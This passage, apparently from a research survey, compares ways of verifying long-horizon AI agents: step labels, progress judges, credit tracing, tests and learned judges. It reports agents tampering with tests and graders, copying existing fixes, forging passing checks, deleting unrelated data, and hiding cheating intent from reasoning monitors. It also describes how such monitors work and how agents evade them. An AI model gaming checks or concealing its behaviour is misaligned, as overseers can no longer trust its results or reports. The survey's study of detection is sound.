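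The end of an episode often doesn't show what went wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 episodes of software, terminal and scientific work. In about 84% of the failed software and terminal episodes, the last step looked correct by itself. In some successful episodes, the agent did serious damage along the way. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and made room by deleting the only copy of a long-running experiment, yet the benchmark counted the task as solved.

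### Finding the step that went wrong

For *AgentProcessBench*, people labelled all 8,509 steps in 1,000 traces of agents using tools. A step gets +1 if it helps, 0 if it is reasonable but makes little difference, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. In the export episode, steps 22 to 30 would get −1 if they relied on the broken date formatting, and step 31 would get +1.

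The researchers then asked 20 models to label the same steps. They measured step accuracy, the share of steps a model labels correctly, and first-error accuracy, the share of episodes in which it identifies the first error or correctly finds none. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned on, scored 81.6% on step accuracy and 65.8% on first-error accuracy.

On the longest quarter of traces in each task set, step accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the model. First-error accuracy fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points.

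Some of this difference follows from how the measures work. To find the first error, a judge must correctly label that step and every step before it. Suppose it has a 97% chance of labelling each step correctly, independent of the other steps. Its step accuracy is 97% at any trace length, but it finds the first error 86% of the time if the error is at step 5, 54% at step 20 and 22% at step 50.

Detecting an error late also lowers first-error accuracy much more than step accuracy. Suppose the agent never repairs the dates and every step from 22 to 60 depends on them. A judge that first flags an error at step 30 mislabels only eight steps, so its step accuracy is 87%, but it has the wrong first error. *AgentProcessBench* suggests a similar explanation, that one early mistake causes many later ones, which make the original harder to identify.

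The mix of episodes probably contributes too. Judges tend to label too many steps +1, which does no harm when an episode has no errors. Failed episodes were usually longer than successful ones, so the longest quarter probably contains fewer error-free episodes. A lenient judge would then do worse on the longest traces even if length itself had no effect. These traces are also short by current standards, averaging 8.5 steps.

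### Locating failures in longer episodes

Rahman and colleagues tested the same skill on much longer traces, some with 200 steps. Their labels depend on a strict definition of a mistake. A step counts only if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent commits to a decision that changes something, so merely reading a file doesn't count.
2. The decision is wrong given what the agent knew at the time.
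3. It leads the task away from any path that could still solve it.

Two people independently marked the first mistake in each episode, and a third resolved their disagreements. The two agreed fairly well on whether an episode contained a mistake (kappa 0.77) and on which step it occurred in (0.73). An episode can still succeed after a mistake if a later step makes up for it.

Six leading models then tried to find the first mistake in the failed episodes.

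| Task set | Average steps | Median step of first mistake | Found exactly | Found within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (software) | 28 | 14 | 7–27% | 17–49% |
| Terminal-Bench (terminal) | 35 | 7 | 23–32% | 40–54% |
| BixBench (biology data) | 12 | 2.5 | 37–63% | 76–84% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that mistakes are harder to find in longer episodes. They say this also holds within each task set, but give no figures. Comparing the task sets can't establish the effect of length, because the tasks differ in many other ways. Most models found the mistake more often in the terminal episodes than in the software ones, even though the terminal episodes were longer. The first mistake usually came earlier in the terminal episodes, so the number of steps before it may matter more than the total number of steps.

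The models were also poor at telling whether an episode contained a mistake at all. The best F1 score was 70% on the software tasks and 88% on the terminal tasks. A judge that flagged every episode would have scored almost as high, at 68% and 86%, because so many episodes contained mistakes. The highest J, calculated from the reported precision and recall, was about 0.28 on the software tasks and 0.41 on the terminal tasks.

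This skill seems to be learnable. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 labelled traces. Gemini 3 Flash used the human labels to write a step-by-step explanation for each trace. Scout first learned to imitate these explanations, then wrote its own analyses and received a reward when its labels matched the human ones.

To reward Scout, Rahman and colleagues multiplied its accuracy on correct steps by its accuracy on incorrect ones. About 91% of the steps were correct, so a model that never found a mistake would label 91% of steps correctly. Averaging its two accuracies (100% and 0%) would still give it 50%, while multiplying them gives it zero. They also gave partial credit for correctly judging whether the episode contained a mistake, because otherwise Scout would have learned nothing from a group of analyses that all missed every mistake.

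Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models, even on scientific tasks it had never seen, though their text doesn't give its accuracy. Scout can also choose among several attempts at a task. *AgentProcessBench* provides some independent evidence that a little training helps. A model's step accuracy on 200 of its traces rose from 55.3% to 74.6% after training on the other 800.

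### Judging progress through a long task

A judge can check how far the agent got instead of looking for mistakes. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 computer tasks into an average of 9.2 sub-goals each, and the agent has to finish the earlier ones before it can attempt the later ones. An agent that fails at the ninth sub-goal scores higher than one that fails at the first, even though neither produces the final file.

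People labelled every step of the recorded episodes, some of them hundreds of steps long. They noted which sub-goal the agent was working on, whether that sub-goal was possible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, received the whole episode, including every screenshot, in one request. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers. The human scores measure agreement between two people who labelled the same episode independently.

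| Question about each step | Best judge | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Which sub-goal is the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is that sub-goal possible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does the step complete the sub-goal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge was nearly as good as a person at recognising a completed sub-goal, but much worse at recognising progress towards one. Completion usually leaves visible evidence, such as a file in the right folder, while progress is often a matter of opinion. Wang and colleagues give the example of a step that adds a useful feature to a program but also introduces a bug. Step 22 of the export episode could be this kind of step, and a judge could reasonably label it either way.

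For training, this favours rewarding completed sub-goals over each step that seems to help. The judge correctly identified the final status of 94.1% of sub-goals, compared with 95.6% for a person. Wang and colleagues don't report results by episode length, so it's unclear whether the judge stays this accurate on the longest episodes.

Step labels can also show waste that the final result doesn't show. In one episode, Claude Opus 5 completed every sub-goal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to any of them.

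### Tracing the final check back to the actions

A trainer can also assign credit to steps without asking a model to judge them. Many tasks already have a program that checks several conditions at the end. If the trainer can see when each condition became true and which action made it true, the trace can show which actions deserve credit. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this.

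One of their examples comes from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulator. The agent has to heat an egg and put it on a countertop. It opens the fridge and finds no egg, finds one on another countertop, takes it, heats it in the microwave and puts it down. The method works as follows:

1. The developer splits the final check into separate conditions: the agent has picked up an egg, the egg is hot, and it is on a countertop. A program combines these back into a verdict, and the developer confirms that it matches the original check on sample episodes, including deliberately altered ones.
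2. After each action, the program records whether each condition is met, unmet, unknown or violated.
3. It links an action to a condition only if the record shows that the action changed the condition, revealed evidence about it, violated it or made it final. Heating the egg is linked to the second condition. Opening the fridge reveals no egg and earns no extra credit.
4. It finds a small set of conditions that decided the result. For an attempt with an above-average reward, it looks for conditions that would have lowered the score if they had been unmet. For a below-average attempt, it looks for conditions that would have raised the score if they had been met. It does this by editing the recorded conditions and recomputing the verdict, so it doesn't need to run new episodes.
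5. It divides the credit or blame for those conditions among the linked actions.
6. It adds the result to the advantage that every action in the episode would normally share.

The last step uses this formula:

final advantage = shared advantage + λ × clip(traced credit, −c, c)

The clip function limits values to between −c and c, so that no single action gets an extreme correction. The constant λ scales the corrections, and by default a typical correction is about half as large as a typical shared advantage. If the evidence for a link is missing or ambiguous, the correction is zero.

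Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, so each failed attempt has a shared advantage of −0.58, as in the earlier GRPO example. In one failed attempt, the agent takes the egg but puts it on the countertop without heating it. In Li and colleagues' discussion of this case, taking the egg can still earn positive credit, while putting it down too early earns blame. With a correction of 0.29 in each direction, the advantages would be:

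| Action | Shared advantage | Correction | Final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the fridge | −0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Take the egg | −0.58 | +0.29 | −0.29 |
| Put the cold egg on the countertop | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.87 |

Training still discourages taking the egg in this attempt, but only a third as strongly as it discourages putting the egg down cold. Taking the egg gets a positive advantage in successful attempts, so over many attempts training should distinguish the useful action from the harmful one sooner.

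Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld and on WebShop, where an agent must find and buy a product that meets a list of requirements. They also tested simpler ways to use the same conditions. The figures are success rates.

| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with only the final result | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| VICT with its links shuffled at random | 79.4% | 67.3% |
| Extra credit only for final actions, such as buying | 86.1% | 75.4% |
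| A direct reward for every condition met | 88.6% | 78.2% |
| VICT | 93.7% | 83.6% |

The shuffled version gave extra credit to the same number of actions but barely did better than GRPO. The improvement therefore depends on crediting the right actions. Rewarding each condition directly achieved about two-thirds of the gain, so much of the benefit comes from using the separate conditions. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, VICT raised success from 72.8% to 91.0% on ALFWorld and from 56.8% to 81.7% on WebShop.

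These tasks are short, with limits of 50 steps on ALFWorld and 15 on WebShop, and larger tasks may be harder to trace. VICT declined to assign credit 8.1% of the time on the ALFWorld tasks, which averaged 5.8 conditions, and 15.8% of the time on a set of airline customer-service tasks, which averaged 11.2. A large program may have thousands of tests, and one edit can affect hundreds of them.

The developer also has to write the code that exposes the conditions, which took 6.5 to 11.5 hours for each kind of task. That is little work per task if thousands of tasks share the same kind of check, as they do in ALFWorld, but a lot if every task needs its own.

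For the export command, the tests could serve as the conditions. Running the date test after every edit would show that it starts failing at step 22 and passes again at step 31. But if no test includes a customer with a comma in their name, there is no condition to trace, and VICT assigns no blame to the step that caused the comma bug. VICT divides the reward among actions more accurately, but it can't correct a reward that was already wrong.

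### Watching for behaviour that tests can't see

A bug fix that an agent copied from the internet passes most tests as easily as one it worked out itself. Rewarding the copied fix is a mistake if the developer wants to train the agent to fix bugs, and only the trace shows that the fix was copied.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team first checked which kinds of suspicious behaviour helped the agent pass the tests. They had already removed some obvious opportunities for such behaviour, for example by blocking internet access on tasks that didn't need it. Across all attempts, suspicious or not, the agent passed the tests 60.0% of the time.

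| Class of behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Interfering with the tests or grading code (two types) | 4% and 8% | 47% and 41% |
| Tailoring the work to the tests or grader (two types) | 30% and 9% | 52% and 56% |
| Searching the project's history | 21% | 57% |
| Seeking an existing solution (two types) | 4% and 7% | 72% and 62% |

Only attempts in which the agent looked for an existing solution passed more often than average. The correlations were all weak, between −0.11 and +0.05, and they don't measure how the behaviour itself affected the chance of passing. An agent may be more likely to interfere with the tests when it is already stuck on a hard task, which would make interference look less effective than it is.

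The team then built a monitor to run during training:

1. It records the agent's commands, internet access, use of the version history, and the files that it opens and edits, along with the final patch.
2. It compares this record with a list of suspicious patterns. Each pattern specifies the evidence to look for, why it matters and what to do about it.
3. If an attempt matches a high-risk pattern, the monitor applies a penalty that lowers the reward for the behaviour.
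4. At regular intervals, a reviewing agent reads a sample of recent traces, giving priority to those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. The team adds any new shortcut that keeps appearing to the list.

The last step is necessary because an agent in training can find shortcuts that nobody expected.

After training, the team compared models trained with and without the monitor on three SWE-bench variants. They called an attempt "hacked" if it triggered the monitor and "clean" if it didn't. These are the averages:

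| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed and clean | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed and hacked | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Total that passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The monitored model had far more clean successes but passed the tests less often overall, so anyone who looked only at the tests would have chosen the unmonitored model. Late in the unmonitored training run, the test pass rate could keep rising while the rate of clean successes fell sharply.

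By the end of that run, hacked attempts had also become more likely to pass than clean ones, at about 76% compared with 65%. Hacked attempts passed more often on all three benchmarks.

But the same monitor that supplied the penalty also decided which attempts were clean. If the model learned a shortcut that the monitor couldn't recognise, the team would have counted it as a clean success. The 0.56% therefore shows only that the model stopped doing what the monitor penalised. The 40.22% may also understate the unmonitored model's ability, since some attempts that used a shortcut might have succeeded without it. An independent review of the clean successes would help settle both questions.

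Simple pattern matching can also miss a lot. Rahman and colleagues identified 65 unsafe actions in their traces, such as deleting data that the task didn't require the agent to touch, and a keyword search would have missed 77% of them. Labelling steps as correct or incorrect also missed many, because 54% of the unsafe actions were in steps that people had labelled correct. A model that reads the whole trace can catch more, but the results vary by model. Different models found an irreversible, destructive action in between 3 and 14 of the successful episodes.

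False alarms also add up over a long episode, as unfair tests do in a long suite. If a monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest steps (an invented figure) and one flag lost the episode its reward, 6% of honest 60-step episodes and 63% of honest 1,000-step episodes would be penalised.

### Reading the model's internal states

A monitor can also use information that never appears in the trace. For each token, a model computes a long list of numbers at each of its layers, and these internal states can reveal something about what the model is doing. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained simple classifiers to recognise cheating from the internal states of Qwen3-8B as it solved programming problems. The model computes these states anyway as it writes, so the monitor needs very little extra computation and can raise an alarm before the model has finished.

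The version of the monitor that combined the internal states with simple features of the finished files had an AUC of 0.997, meaning it scored a cheating attempt higher than an honest attempt at the same problem 99.7% of the time. It added about 8 milliseconds.

The study also compares ways to train such a monitor. If an agent tampers with one test but another test still fails, the attempt to cheat has failed. Many monitors learn only from successful cheating, so they classify this attempt as innocent. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, monitors trained this way had an AUC of only 0.13 to 0.65 at detecting all attempts to cheat, where guessing would score 0.5. Monitors trained on every attempt, successful or not, reached 0.96 to 1.00. The agent's training should discourage failed attempts too, because an agent that keeps trying may eventually succeed.

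When Jiang and colleagues used the monitor as a penalty in GRPO, the share of passing solutions that involved cheating fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. The monitor stayed accurate as the model changed.

That is encouraging, but the episodes had at most three turns of up to 600 tokens each, so it is weak evidence about work that takes hours. The cheating may also have been unusually easy to recognise, since 98.2% of the attempts involved editing the tests where the agent could do so. The model that labelled the attempts had access to some of the same file features as the combined monitor, which could make the two agree more often. Earlier work that Jiang and colleagues cite has shown that models can learn to evade monitors of this kind.

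### When good work gets a low score

People find it harder to agree on how well an agent worked than on what it achieved. In *OSWorld-Pro*, two people who independently labelled the same steps had a kappa of 0.94 on whether a step completed a sub-goal, 0.87 on whether it made progress, and 0.85 on whether the sub-goal was possible. All three are high, but the annotators were trained and had detailed guidelines and 5 to 20 hours for each task. Less reliable labels would make it harder to train a step-scoring model and to tell whether it works.

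An unusual route can also look like a mistake. If the bookkeeping program already has a reporting tool that can write spreadsheets, the agent might make the export command call it. A rubric written for new export code might lower the score for this, although the feature works and the program is simpler. Rosset and colleagues keep separate process and outcome scores partly because an agent can succeed by an unexpected but valid path. *AgentProcessBench* also found that judges sometimes marked good steps as wrong because they had imagined rules that weren't in the task.

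Even real mistakes are a poor guide to whether an episode succeeds. In Rahman and colleagues' data, 44% of the successful software episodes contained a mistake by their definition. The agents usually recovered because a failing test or an error message alerted them to the problem. Subtracting points for every mistake would lower the reward for all of these successes. Half of the failed software episodes had no single decisive mistake, because they went wrong gradually.

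Rewarding an agent for its share of good steps can also teach it to give up. Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate of the five agents in *AgentProcessBench*, but a relatively high share of its steps were correct because it tended to stop early on difficult tasks. An agent that takes three sensible steps towards the export command and then quits scores 100%, while one that makes five mistakes in 60 steps but delivers a working command scores 92%.

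### What the agent did and what it says it did

A trace contains two kinds of evidence. The software that runs the agent records the agent's actions and what the tools returned. The agent also writes about its work in its reasoning and messages. The agent can't change the record of a command, but it can describe the command honestly, misleadingly or not at all.

Training can change these descriptions without changing the behaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a coding agent during training for showing an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the agent learned to hide its intention and kept cheating.

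The penalty had made the reasoning a worse guide to what the agent was doing, so a developer who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the problem was mostly solved. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend against putting strong training pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning.

The Qwen team's monitor has the advantage of reading the record of actions, which is harder to corrupt than the agent's own description of its work. If an agent opens a page that contains the solution, the record includes the visit whether or not the agent mentions it. Penalising the visit can still push the agent towards a shortcut that the monitor doesn't recognise. But it gives the agent no reason to describe its work less honestly unless the monitor also reads the description.

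Tool outputs need more caution, because the agent often chooses what produces them. A pass from the project's original test suite is good evidence, but an "all tests passed" message printed by a script the agent wrote itself is worthless, even though the trace records it accurately. Rahman and colleagues found agents that forged a passing check or simulated a finished run, most often on open-ended tasks where no automatic check could expose them. A verifier therefore has to know which program produced an output and whether the agent could have altered it.

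Reasoning can still help explain an action. Deleting a file might be a careless mistake, a necessary cleanup or an attempt to hide something, and the command looks the same in each case. Some harnesses, such as OpenHands, don't record the reasoning. When Rahman and colleagues tested judges on OpenHands traces, the judges had only actions and outputs to work from.

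## Which signal does best when they are compared on the same tasks?

When researchers compare several signals on the same episodes or in the same kind of training run, combining program checks with a model's judgment usually works better than using either alone. Which single signal does better depends mainly on the quality of the checks and the strength of the judge.

Nearly all the comparisons are between tests and judges, because even the models that read the trace mostly return one score for the whole episode.

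### Agreement with human reviewers

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, including browsers, spreadsheets and drawing tools. For each application, a coding agent wrote a program that inspects the application's state directly, for example by reading a browser's database or a saved document. Each task has a checklist, with an average of 6.9 items, and an attempt succeeds only if every item passes.

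Wei and colleagues compared these programs with a judge by having people review finished episodes from 120 of the tasks. The judge and the programs used the same checklists. The judge first read the trace to find the steps most likely to contain evidence for each checklist item, then examined the screenshots from those steps and could request others.

| Agreement with people | Programs | Judge |
|---|---|---|
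| On whether the task succeeded | 113 of 120 (94%) | 95 of 120 (79%) |
| On individual checklist items | 97.3% | 92.2% |

The gap grew from 5 points on items to 15 points on tasks because a single wrong item can change a task's verdict. If the judge's mistakes were independent and each one changed the verdict, the judge would have agreed with people on only about 57% of tasks. It agreed on many more, so its mistakes must cluster in certain episodes or fall on tasks that had failed anyway.

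Many errors a judge misses are hard to see. For example, an agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. This looks almost right in a screenshot, but a program that reads the cells can detect the error.

The gap was wider on tasks with a lot of terminal work. A terminal window shows only the most recent output, so an error message may have scrolled out of sight before the screenshot. The judge then has to infer what happened from the remaining lines, while a program can check the resulting file.

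Two features of the study favour the programs. Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks with a requirement that programs couldn't reliably check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects two boxes. They had also used a model to help repair the programs. When agents attempted 450 simple tasks, the programs disagreed with a model's verdicts on 159. The programs were wrong in 76 of those cases, and an automatic process fixed 68 of the 76.

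These repairs, which relied on a judging model, raised the programs' agreement with people on the 120 tasks from 85.2% to 94.1%. Without them, the programs would have led the judge by about 6 points instead of 15.

In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) compared a judge with tests on a much larger set of 43,445 coding episodes, but without human reviewers. They trained the judge to predict the test results from the trace. It agreed with the tests on 78% of episodes, though a judge that accepted everything would have agreed on 66%. It accepted 85% of the episodes that passed and 36% of those that failed, which gives a J of 0.49 if the tests are always right.

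They aren't always right, and nobody checked which was correct in the 9,520 episodes where the two disagreed. The result still shows how much training can matter, because the same model correctly rejected only 51 of the 14,704 failures before training. Hu and Chong also dropped episodes longer than 64,000 tokens, so the figures don't cover the longest work.

### Training agents with different rewards

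Agreement with people doesn't show how well an agent will learn from a signal. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested this directly. They had a model generate 1,000 simulated services, such as shops and travel sites, each with a database and a set of tools. They then used GRPO to train Qwen3 models of three sizes on 3,315 tasks, with three different verifiers:

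- **Judge only:** a model reads the trace and decides whether the agent completed the task.
- **Code only:** a program compares the database before and after the episode and checks the agent's final answer.
- **Judge with code results:** a model reads the trace together with the program's findings and makes the final decision.

The table gives success rates on three benchmarks that Wang and colleagues didn't use for training. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls tools correctly, τ²-bench simulates customer service, and MCP-Universe uses real online tools. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

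| Benchmark | Size | Untrained | Judge only | Code only | Judge with code results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 4 | 54.9% | 51.9% | 55.7% | 64.5% |
| | 8 | 53.8% | 55.5% | 60.0% | 65.9% |
| | 14 | 61.3% | 65.4% | 65.0% | 70.2% |
| τ²-bench | 4 | 15.8% | 15.7% | 14.9% | 22.6% |
| | 8 | 26.4% | 26.4% | 29.6% | 33.5% |
| | 14 | 36.7% | 31.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% |
| MCP-Universe | 4 | 6.2% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
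| | 8 | 6.7% | 10.6% | 5.6% | 11.2% |
| | 14 | 8.4% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 12.3% |

The judge with code results did best in every row except one, where it tied. On τ²-bench, the largest model got worse after training with either signal alone and improved slightly after training with both.

Wang and colleagues conclude that code alone is better than a judge alone, but the judge was ahead in six of the nine rows of their results, including all three for MCP-Universe.

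The code probably did poorly because the simulated services have faults of their own. When Wang and colleagues had two models review a sample of 100 services, the models found bugs in 74% and 83%, though many of the bugs affected only unusual cases. Suppose an agent places an order correctly, but a faulty tool fails to save it. The code finds no order in the database and rejects the attempt. A judge that sees both the correct tool call and the missing order can attribute the failure to the service.

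The reward scales also differed. The judge with code results could give 0.1 for partial success, while the code-only verifier gave either 1 or 0, so some of the improvement may come from the partial credit.

To test the combined verifier's consistency, Wang and colleagues had three models each grade the same 100 episodes five times. The five verdicts were not all the same on 9.2% of episodes for GPT-5.1, 18.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23.7% for Qwen3.5. Two gradings of the same episode differed less often, between 4.5% and 11.9% of the time.

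These figures measure consistency, not accuracy, and apply only to judges that received the code results. A judge without those results might change its judgment more often.

These episodes are short, at 8.5 steps on average and 20 at most, but the benefit of training still shrank as tasks needed more tool calls. Training with the combined verifier raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 26.7 points on the BFCLv3 tasks that needed the fewest calls, 15.3 on the middle group and 1.1 on those that needed the most. Wang and colleagues suggest that success on hard tasks depends more on the model's existing ability. They don't give this breakdown for the other two verifiers, so it's unclear whether the combined verifier's lead also shrinks on tasks that need more calls.

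#### A learned judge and a test suite

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on coding tasks in *SWE-RM*. They trained a judge that reads an agent's entire trace and returns a score between 0 and 1 for whether it fixed the bug. They then trained a coding agent with tests, with the judge, or with both. The combined reward is the judge's score, plus 1 if the tests pass, minus 0.5 if the agent didn't finish. Attempts that pass the tests therefore rank above those that fail, and the judge's score ranks attempts with the same test result.

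On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained with both solved 54.8% of issues, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. The combined reward also did best on four other benchmarks:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and judge | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Judge only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
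| A less reliable judge | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The judge and the tests worked about equally well on their own. The agent learned slowly at first with tests alone, because a pass-or-fail reward gives no information when every attempt in a group fails. With the judge alone, it learned quickly at first but improved less later, probably because of errors in the judge's scores. Shum and colleagues trained the judge on traces labelled by test results, so it isn't fully independent of tests.

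In the last row of the table, the less reliable judge was about as good as the others at picking the best of several attempts, yet it produced a far worse agent.

Shum and colleagues had noticed the problem with two early versions of their judge. Choosing among attempts with version A raised the success rate by 4.7 points, and version B raised it by 4.5. But an agent trained with A improved steadily, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

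This is because choosing an attempt depends only on which score is highest, while training uses every score. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the export command, and two work. The advantages below come from the GRPO formula.

| Attempt | Works? | Judge A's score | Advantage | Judge B's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.9 | +1.13 | 0.9 | +1.27 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.8 | +0.85 | 0.3 | −1.50 |
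| 3 | No | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.7 | +0.35 |
| 4 | No | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.6 | −0.12 |

Both judges would choose attempt 1, which works. But training with judge B would encourage a broken attempt, and it would discourage a working one more than any other attempt in the group.

Two other measures, AUC and calibration, show the difference. AUC measures how well a judge's scores separate successes from failures, and in this example it is 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B. Calibration measures how closely the scores match real success rates. If a judge is well calibrated, attempts it scores at 0.9 succeed about 90% of the time. The AUCs of the two real judges differed by 0.095, and A's calibration error was a third of B's.

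#### Filtering code for training

Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, found that the best way to use tests depends on how good the tests are. They used model-written tests to decide which programs to include in the training data. The programs were short and each was written in a single response, so the results apply only indirectly to agents.

Accepting programs that passed only 70% of the tests improved the trained model when the tests were thorough, but made it worse when they were basic. A program that fails a few thorough tests may still be good, and the failures may come from mistakes in the tests. Using a model's judgment to soften the pass-or-fail rule could also help. Gureja and colleagues report that these looser filters gained 2 to 4 points.

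Requiring two tests instead of one improved the trained model by 3 points, but requiring three or four gave a worse model than requiring two. The stricter filter had removed a disproportionate share of the hard problems.

### Choosing the best of several attempts

Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe an early version of the combined approach in *R2E-Gym*. They had a coding agent attempt each issue in SWE-bench Verified 26 times, then compared ways of choosing one attempt. The benchmark's hidden tests were used to grade the chosen attempt, so the test-based selector couldn't use them. Instead, it used the project's existing tests and new ones written by a second agent. The judge was a model trained to predict from the trace and the final patch whether an attempt had succeeded.

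| How the attempt was chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, no choice | 34.4% |
| Judge only | 42.8% |
| Tests only | 43.7% |
| Judge and existing tests | 47.4% |
| Judge, existing tests and new tests | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice | 64.4% |

Each signal alone achieved about 30% of the possible gain over a single attempt, and the combination achieved 55%.

Results from the tests stopped improving because the tests often couldn't separate correct patches from incorrect ones. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the new tests gave different results for the best-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Many tests didn't reproduce the bug, and others failed even on the correct fix. In rare cases, a test passed an incorrect patch and failed a correct one.

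The judge stalled for a different reason. When Jain and colleagues gave it only the final patch, its score fell from 42.8% to 37.6%, so it relied heavily on the trace. Some parts of the trace, such as command output, may have been useful. But in a failed attempt that the judge had accepted, they found that it gave the most weight to passages where the agent said its fix worked.

The combined method first keeps the attempts that the judge scores highest. It then ranks these by how many tests they pass, using the judge's scores to break ties. An overconfident closing message can lead the judge to score a bad patch too highly, but it doesn't help the patch pass tests.

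#### When a stronger judge changes the result

Tests and judges no longer tied when Shum and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison with 32 attempts per issue, two stronger agents and their own judge.

| Selection method | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Tests written by a model (two methods) | 52.6% and 54.6% | 65.0% and 67.6% |
| Older judges (two models) | 51.2% and 53.2% | 65.4% and 66.2% |
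| SWE-RM | 62.0% | 74.6% |

The older judges did no better than the tests, and with the stronger agent they did worse than making no choice. SWE-RM beat both the older judges and the tests by at least 7 points.

Part of its advantage came from reading whole traces. Shum and colleagues describe an input limit of 32,000 tokens as typical of earlier judges. At that limit, only 12.5% of the Qwen3-Coder-Max traces would fit, and the success rate after selection was 67.4%, barely above that of a single attempt. At 256,000 tokens, every trace fit and the rate rose to 74.4%.

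The test-based methods here had to use tests written by a model, so the result doesn't mean that a judge beats a good test suite. Human-written tests existed for the same issues, but the benchmark used them to measure success, so a selector that used them would have been perfect by definition.

#### Scout's results

Rahman and colleagues tested whether Scout, their small model trained to find mistaken steps, could choose among attempts better than much larger models. Scout's score for each attempt was the probability it gave that the whole attempt was correct. They used five attempts for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and about three for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

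| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Single attempt, GPT-5.4 | 81.8% | 76.2% |
| Single attempt, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.4% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash chooses | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Scout chooses | 90.2% | 78.0% |

Scout did best on both benchmarks, but by small absolute margins. It beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by about five tasks on Terminal-Bench and Gemini 3 Flash by three issues out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified.

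Most of Scout's training traces came from terminal work, which probably explains its larger lead there. Scout may also have seen other attempts at some of the same tasks during training. BixBench is a better test of general skill because Scout's training included no scientific work. Choosing with Scout raised the success rate on BixBench from 50.1% to 53.2%.

Rahman and colleagues compared Scout only with other models, so it's unknown whether Scout would beat a selector that runs tests, or whether adding tests would improve Scout.

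### Comparing scores for individual steps

Step-level scores are harder to compare because each scoring method usually comes with its own training method. If one agent does better, either could be the reason.

*SignalBench* avoids this problem by testing 21 scoring methods without training an agent. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler and colleagues (2026), in *QVal*, describe what appears to be the same test under a new name. It works as follows:

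1. Take a point in an episode where the agent could do several different things.
2. For each action, estimate the final reward to expect if a strong reference agent took over afterwards. This is the action's Q-value.
3. Have the scoring method rate the same actions.
4. Check whether its scores put the actions in the same order as the Q-values.

Suppose the reference agent would finish the export command 80% of the time after reading the existing date code, and 50% of the time after rewriting that code without reading it. A good method scores the first action higher, whatever the exact numbers.

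In more than 1,200 evaluations across four environments and six models, prompting a model to score the actions consistently did better than recent, more elaborate methods, and this held for models of different sizes. The methods compared include some that use a model's own confidence and others that measure how similar pieces of text are.

This is good evidence that a developer should try a simple prompt before building anything complicated. But a Q-value depends on which agent finishes the task, so an ambitious rewrite might have a high Q-value for a strong reference agent and a low one for the weaker agent in training. The test also only compares step-level methods with each other, so it can't show whether any of them would do better than a test suite or a judge of the whole episode.

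### Why the winners differ

| Study | Signals compared | Task length | Ground truth | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Programs, judge | 19 to 74 steps on average, depending on the agent | Human verdicts on 120 tasks | Programs |
| Wang and colleagues | Code, judge, both | 8.5 steps on average | Success on other benchmarks after training | Both |
| Shum and colleagues, training | Tests, judge, both | Coding tasks, up to hundreds of thousands of tokens | Benchmark tests after training | Both |
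| Shum and colleagues, selection | Model-written tests, judges | Mostly 32,000 to 64,000 tokens | Benchmark tests | Judge (SWE-RM) |
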